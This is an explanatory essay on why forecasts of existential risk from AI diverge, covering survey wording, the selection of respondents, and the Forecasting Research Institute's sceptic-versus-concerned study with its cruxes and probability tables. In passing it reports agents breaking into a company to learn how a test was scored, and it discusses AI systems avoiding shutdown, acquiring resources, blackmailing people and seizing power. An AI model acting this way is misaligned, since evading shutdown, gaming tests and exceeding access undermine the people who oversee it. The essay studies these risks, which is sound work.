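*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes an experiment that gave 241 models from 33 developers the general AI Impacts wording. The paper warns that the answers aren't independent judgments and probably echo the models' training data, including published polls of experts. The models' 10% estimate therefore shouldn't count as support for the researchers who gave the same number. The experiment could easily be repeated with the loss-of-control wording, but a reversal might only show that the models had learned human habits of speech.

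### Writing the boundary into the survey

Surveys could reduce some of the confusion by telling people where each case belongs. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a Delphi study, in which a panel answers in several rounds and can revise its answers after seeing what others thought. The study asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI over five years. Its scheme puts harm that requires a person to use AI as a weapon under weapons and cyberattacks. AI Impacts gave its participants no such rule. Even under the Delphi study's rule, a system that helps somebody make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in two categories.

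The study's definitions of severity caused a different problem. "Substantial" harm meant 1 to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million, and "severe" harm meant up to a million deaths or a loss of $100 million to $10 billion. An accident that killed fifty people and cost $5 billion would be substantial by one measure and severe by the other, so two experts who expect the same accident could give different answers depending on whether they look at the deaths or the money. At the top of the severe range, the scale implicitly treats each death as equivalent to a loss of $10,000.

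A detailed definition can thus bring out disagreements that a vague one would have hidden. It is still better, because readers can see what caused them. When a survey uses a word like "disempowerment", readers can't tell that respondents understood it differently unless somebody asks them what they took it to mean.

### Fifty-nine leaders and the word "disempowerment"

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in existential risk and AI safety, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%.

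The question didn't mention AI. One respondent thought full extinction was fairly hard to bring about and put most of the probability on the after-effects of technological progress, such as a nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed. The 25% is therefore not strictly a probability that AI destroys or disempowers humanity, though most of it probably is about AI, given who answered.

The comments show that respondents also disagreed about what they were estimating. One wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no present-day humans were around. Another counted only futures in which few or none of our values survive, which excluded those in which people deliberately hand over to a successor species that shares many of those values. A third put the chance of extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of disempowerment,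 but thought disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another respondent asked how much control most people have over their time even today.

Suppose a respondent gives an 8% chance to extinction, 12% to a world run by AI systems indifferent to human values, and 30% to a world run by AI systems that preserve them. She would answer 20% if she takes disempowerment to require the loss of human values, and 50% if she takes it to require only that humans are no longer in charge. This 30-point difference is most of the gap between the lower and upper quartiles of the actual answers. Nobody can tell from the published figures how much of the real spread comes from different readings of the question.

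Definitions are less likely to explain the gap between the summit and the AI Impacts surveys. The closest comparison is the AI Impacts question with a 100-year limit, which had a median of 5% in 2023. The summit's median is five times as high, but changing the cause in the AI Impacts question changed the median by a factor of two at most. The summit's question also included causes other than AI, which should have raised its figure a little, and had an earlier deadline, which should have lowered it. The difference more likely comes from who answered, since people who think the risk is tiny seldom choose to work on preventing it.

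The organisers also asked whether people who work on existential risk should put more or less effort into various problems. AI-enabled human takeover, which includes permanent authoritarian states, had the strongest support. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more or much more work on it. On a scale from −2 to +2, it averaged +0.78, while takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14. The negative score came almost entirely from respondents who expected AGI after 2032.

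These leaders may have marked human takeover up because they think too few people are working on it, rather than because they now consider it the greater danger. One respondent said this of their own answers. A reader also pointed out that the question didn't make clear whether total effort was fixed. Anyone who assumed it was had to mark something else down, and may have chosen misaligned AI because it already gets a lot of attention. The survey never asked respondents to divide their probability of catastrophe between human and AI takeover, so nobody knows how much of the 25% comes from each.

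The same reader objected to the sample, arguing that the summit had invited people partly because they belonged to one cluster of opinion, which accounts for perhaps 30% of the thinking on the subject. The reader added that the summit then gave attendees memos by prominent members of that cluster, some of which promoted work on human takeover, and reported the attendees' survey answers as the views of the field's leaders. An organiser replied that attendees had voted those memos up the reading list, and that many had probably answered the survey before reading them. Another critic named five groups that think differently, including campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee thought that two or three of the five were decently represented.

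Both criticisms are fair, but they apply more to the 25% figure than to the disagreement among the guests. Choosing guests from one circle should make their answers more alike, yet estimates at the summit ranged from 5% to 95%.

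## What still divides forecasters when definitions match

Optimists and pessimists about AI can still give very different estimates when they answer the same question, which suggests that they don't disagree mainly because they count different catastrophes. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a Forecasting Research Institute study in which 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI debated one definition of catastrophe for eight weeks in April and May 2023. At the end, the median sceptic put the risk by 2100 at 0.12%, and the median participant in the concerned group put it at 20%.

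### Eight weeks on one definition

Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting events a year or two ahead, and the other two were experts. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, had recommended many of them.

The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the world's population below one million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. The definition excludes both a permanent dictatorship and an AI takeover in which people survive and the economy grows.

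Participants wrote out their reasons, argued on a forum and had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other group. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Afterwards each group could list the other's best arguments much as the other would have, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

The debate changed the forecasts little. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed this to how politicians and the public had reacted to recent AI progress, not to the sceptics' arguments. Another moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI takeover. That participant may have been no more hopeful than before, so part of the small convergence may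 reflect a change in how outcomes were classified.

The groups also disagreed about a milder outcome. The median sceptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the median concerned participant gave 32%. The ratio between these estimates is much smaller than for existential catastrophe, but the gap in percentage points is larger, as it was when Christiano and Adelstein both used broad definitions.

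The gap between experts and superforecasters in the study is wider than usual because Rosenberg and colleagues chose people who disagreed. In the institute's larger 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Those estimates differ by a factor of eight, compared with about 170 for the study's two groups in 2023. The study shows that people can disagree enormously even when they share definitions, but it doesn't measure how many people do.

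### Looking for the question that would settle it

The researchers and participants came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", mostly events by 2030 that might change people's minds about 2100. Participants then estimated how likely the most promising ones were and what they would think about 2100 if each happened.

No single question explained most of the gap. The one that explained the largest share was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answers from a typical pair of opponents, whom the study calls Blake and Yael, were as follows.

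| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of existential catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which Rosenberg and colleagues combine into about 22%. The gap that the pair should expect once they know the answer is then

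0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points,

or about one point less than before. They would come closer only if the evaluators found nothing, because that would reassure Yael. Bad news would push them further apart.

Other sceptics would react more strongly than Blake. The median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, to 1%, if evaluators found these abilities, but gave that only a 1% chance. In general, the sceptics said that demonstrations would persuade them more than theory. The Hugging Face breach of 2026 is closer to such a demonstration than anything they had seen in 2023. But the agents broke into the company to learn how a test was scored, which doesn't show that they could survive a determined attempt to shut them down.

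The two groups would respond differently to the same events. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates by 2030, the concerned group's median would drop to 6%, while the sceptics' wouldn't change. Both groups gave a 5% chance that, by 2030, there would be a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who had thought carefully about it accepted. This would cut the concerned group's median to 2% but leave the sceptics' at 0.1%, so the sceptics' optimism evidently doesn't depend on a theoretical solution.

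### From 2100 to the year 3023

The groups' estimates were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. The set included extinction, the human population falling by at least half, and average wellbeing falling below 4 out of 10, whether caused by misuse, misalignment or, for some outcomes, an accident. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that at least one would happen, and the median concerned participant gave 40%.

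But the question had changed to cover both more outcomes and a longer period. An intermediate question, with the wider outcomes but the old deadline, lets us see the effect of each change.

| Event | Sceptics | Concerned | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 | 167 |
| Any of the wider outcomes by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 27.4 | 4.6 |
| Any of the wider outcomes by 3023 | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |

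Widening the outcome accounts for most of the fall in the ratio, but it makes the gap in percentage points bigger. Only the later date brings the groups closer by both measures. (Changing the date first might have divided the credit differently.)

The later date narrows the gap between the groups because they expect trouble at different times. The concerned group put 35% on the years before 2100, 3% on the following century and 1% on the eight centuries after that. The sceptics put 7.6%, 12% and 20% on the same periods. The sceptics' figures add up to almost 40% rather than 30% because each is the median of a separate set of answers, and medians don't necessarily add up. The ten-point gap in the last row is therefore also approximate.

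If the two sides counted the same outcomes, they would give roughly similar numbers for bad outcomes over a thousand years, but not for catastrophes this century. Their agreement about the longer period is less useful than it sounds, because people who expect most of the danger after 2200 can leave much of the work to later generations, who will know far more about AI, and people who expect it before 2100 can't.

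Dividing the estimates for 2100 by cause shows where the groups differ most.

| Event by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction intentionally | 0.02% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction unintentionally | 0.01% | 3% |
| People use AI to cause human extinction | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| Misuse of AI causes a large fall in human wellbeing | 4% | 2% |

The groups differ by a factor of 600 on intentional extinction by AI but by a factor of only about 17 on extinction through misuse. The sceptics are more pessimistic than the other group about the harm misuse might do to people who survive. Excluding misuse would not have brought the two groups' estimates closer together, because they disagree most about intentional extinction by AI, which a narrow estimate still covers.

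### The disagreements that survive

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts people's premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Agreeing on a definition addresses only the definitional premises.

The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed about how likely a capable AI system is to have goals that are dangerous to people. The sceptics argued that few of the many possible goals require killing everyone. One compared it to hunting down every last cockroach on Earth, which no one in their right mind would do. They also argued that deception and violence take effort and invite retaliation, so a system might do better without them. The concerned group replied that AI could destroy humanity without hating anyone, by using land and energy that people need. They also thought that limiting a system's goals wouldn't reliably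 stop it from seeking power, and that somebody would eventually build a system without such limits.

Comparing humans to cockroaches is comforting because cockroaches survive almost anywhere. The concerned group preferred a comparison to large mammals, many of which died out on most continents after humans arrived. People are easier to harm than cockroaches because we depend on farms, power stations and supply chains, but large mammals couldn't see the danger coming and organise against it, as people might.

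The two groups made similar forecasts about AI capabilities. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI will outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of the areas that matter to the economy. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The median sceptic said 2450, and the median concerned participant said 2045. The sceptics expected that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that cost or deliberate choice might keep powerful AI from spreading. They gave a 20% chance that people develop such AI by 2100 but don't deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group. The concerned group expected AI to speed up AI research, and thought a system without robots could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it.

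The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), suggests that the two groups now agree closely about capabilities. Both gave an 80% chance that most of the survey's panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. Their forecasts of AI's impact on society by 2040 were also nearly identical. Both groups may be underestimating the pace of progress. In April and May they expected the best model at the end of 2026 to complete software tasks of about three and a half hours with 80% reliability, but by 8 May METR had already measured one at just over three hours.

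The panel doesn't establish that experts and superforecasters now agree about the risk, because its experts include economists and industry leaders and so are a different group from the safety researchers of 2023. The 2023 participants also agreed about powerful AI by 2100, yet their estimates of existential catastrophe differed by a factor of about 170. Even very fast economic growth might not settle the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how a year of more than 15% global growth before 2070 would affect their estimate of the risk. Ten said it would raise it, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people can control powerful AI, and others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

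The participants also disagreed about how well institutions correct mistakes. Sceptics tended to think that many things must go wrong before humanity dies out, while concerned participants tended to think that many things must go right for it to survive. An invented example shows how much this matters. Imagine four independent challenges, each with a 50% chance of going badly. If only four failures together are fatal, the risk is

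0.5⁴ = 6.25%.

If any one failure is fatal, the risk is

1 − 0.5⁴ = 93.75%.

The two forecasters agree about every challenge and disagree only about whether people can recover from a failure.

The concerned group was unsure how much society would learn from smaller disasters. Participants considered a scenario in which, by 2030, AI kills a large number of people in one event and a larger number in another. The concerned group's median estimate of existential catastrophe in that scenario was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question. It was 17% when they spent about an hour on a slightly different version, which is lower than their estimate without the disasters. Presumably some of them had come to expect such events to frighten governments into acting. But the lowest answer to the second version was 6% or less and the highest was 90% or more, so the median doesn't represent a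 shared view. Many in this group had also expected new policies to have little effect on their estimates, yet a few lowered them substantially that same spring because policymakers had begun to pay attention.

Forecasters also disagree about the moral question of whether a future run by AI could be good. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that some participants didn't regard the displacement of humans as necessarily bad, and that some sceptics expected people and AI to merge gradually. It concedes that its definition of AI takeover may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad. Two people who both give a 50% chance that AI runs the world by 2150 will give a 40% and a 10% chance of catastrophe if one thinks 80% of those futures would be terrible and the other thinks 20% would. More evidence about AI might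 change what they expect such a future to be like, but it can't settle how much human control is worth.

Several of these disputes stem from a disagreement about evidence. The concerned group put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps than the sceptics, who put more trust in the observation that the world usually changes slowly. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that if a long argument fails to persuade people with good forecasting records, that is strong evidence against it. This has some force, but those records are for much shorter forecasts. In one well-known comparison, the average question was open for 214 days. Another commenter asked whether the concerned group also trusts long theoretical arguments on subjects other than AI. That would be well worth testing, but nobody has done so.

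### When a remedy for one risk increases another

Forecasters with the same total risk estimate can still want opposite policies. For example, merging a country's leading AI companies into a single national project would give them less reason to release a model they distrust, although foreign competitors would remain. But it would also put the most powerful systems under one leadership. That would rule out Davidson's suggestion that two companies could check each other's models for secret loyalties.

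Two advisers could both put the total risk at 20% and agree that a merger would cut the risk from misaligned AI by a third but raise the risk of a power grab by a third.

| | Misaligned AI | Power grab | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First adviser, before the merger | 15% | 5% | 20% |
| First adviser, after the merger | 10% | 6.7% | 16.7% |
| Second adviser, before the merger | 5% | 15% | 20% |
| Second adviser, after the merger | 3.3% | 20% | 23.3% |

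The first should support the merger and the second should oppose it, although they have the same P(doom) and agree about what the merger would do. More generally, if the merger cuts a misalignment risk *M* by a fraction *a* and raises a power-grab risk *G* by a fraction *b*, it lowers the total only when

a × M > b × G.

Conversely, publishing the weights of powerful models makes it harder for one group to monopolise AI, but easier for a terrorist to get a system that nobody can withdraw.

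The median answers from 2023 suggest that real forecasters would disagree about such policies. The concerned group thought AI causing extinction itself was a far greater danger by 2100 than misuse, so they might favour a measure that reduced the first risk and increased the second. The sceptics gave extinction by AI only a few hundredths of a percent, but gave a large fall in wellbeing through misuse 4%. Sceptics who care mainly about people's lives this century might reasonably reject the same measure, though those who think extinction is hundreds of times worse than such a fall might not.

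### One table for both sides

Two forecasters can check whether they really disagree by each filling in a table with the probabilities of outcomes, sorted by cause, severity and date. Each possible future must go in exactly one cell, so they first need to agree on rules for mixed cases. For example, they might classify a would-be dictator losing control of his AI system as misaligned AI, and date a catastrophe from when people can no longer reverse it. They should also assume the same amount of effort to prevent disaster. Each should then fill in the table before seeing the other's numbers. The probabilities, including the chance that none of these outcomes happens, must add up to 100%.

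Here are invented answers from two people, Maya and Leon, with Maya's figure first in each cell.

| Main cause | Most people die by 2100 | Most people live but permanently lose control by 2100 | Either outcome, 2100–2200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 8% / 1% | 7% / 6% | 2% / 6% |
| Misuse | 1% / 1% | 3% / 4% | 1% / 2% |
| Structural causes | 1% / 1% | 3% / 3% | 1% / 3% |
| **Total** | **10% / 3%** | **13% / 13%** | **4% / 11%** |

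Both totals are 27%. But if Maya counts only misaligned AI before 2100 and Leon counts everything, she will give a P(doom) of 15% and he will give 27%, so he will sound more pessimistic. If both count only mass death by 2100, Maya will sound more pessimistic, with 10% to Leon's 3%.

Maya and Leon can also use the cells to decide what to discuss. They differ by no more than a point on any kind of misuse, so a long argument about terrorists and dictators would achieve little. Their largest difference, seven points, is over whether misaligned AI will kill most people this century. Since they nearly agree about the chance that it takes control by 2100 and leaves people alive, they should discuss why Maya expects so many takeovers to be deadly. They should then discuss why Leon's estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in the next century is three times hers.

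Maya and Leon should compare ratios as well as percentage points, and treat the individual numbers with caution. Having to divide up 100% may lower everyone's estimates of disaster, as it seems to have done in the AI Impacts survey, but it would affect both of theirs. If they agree on every cell but still give different figures for P(doom), they can see from the table which cells one of them is leaving out.
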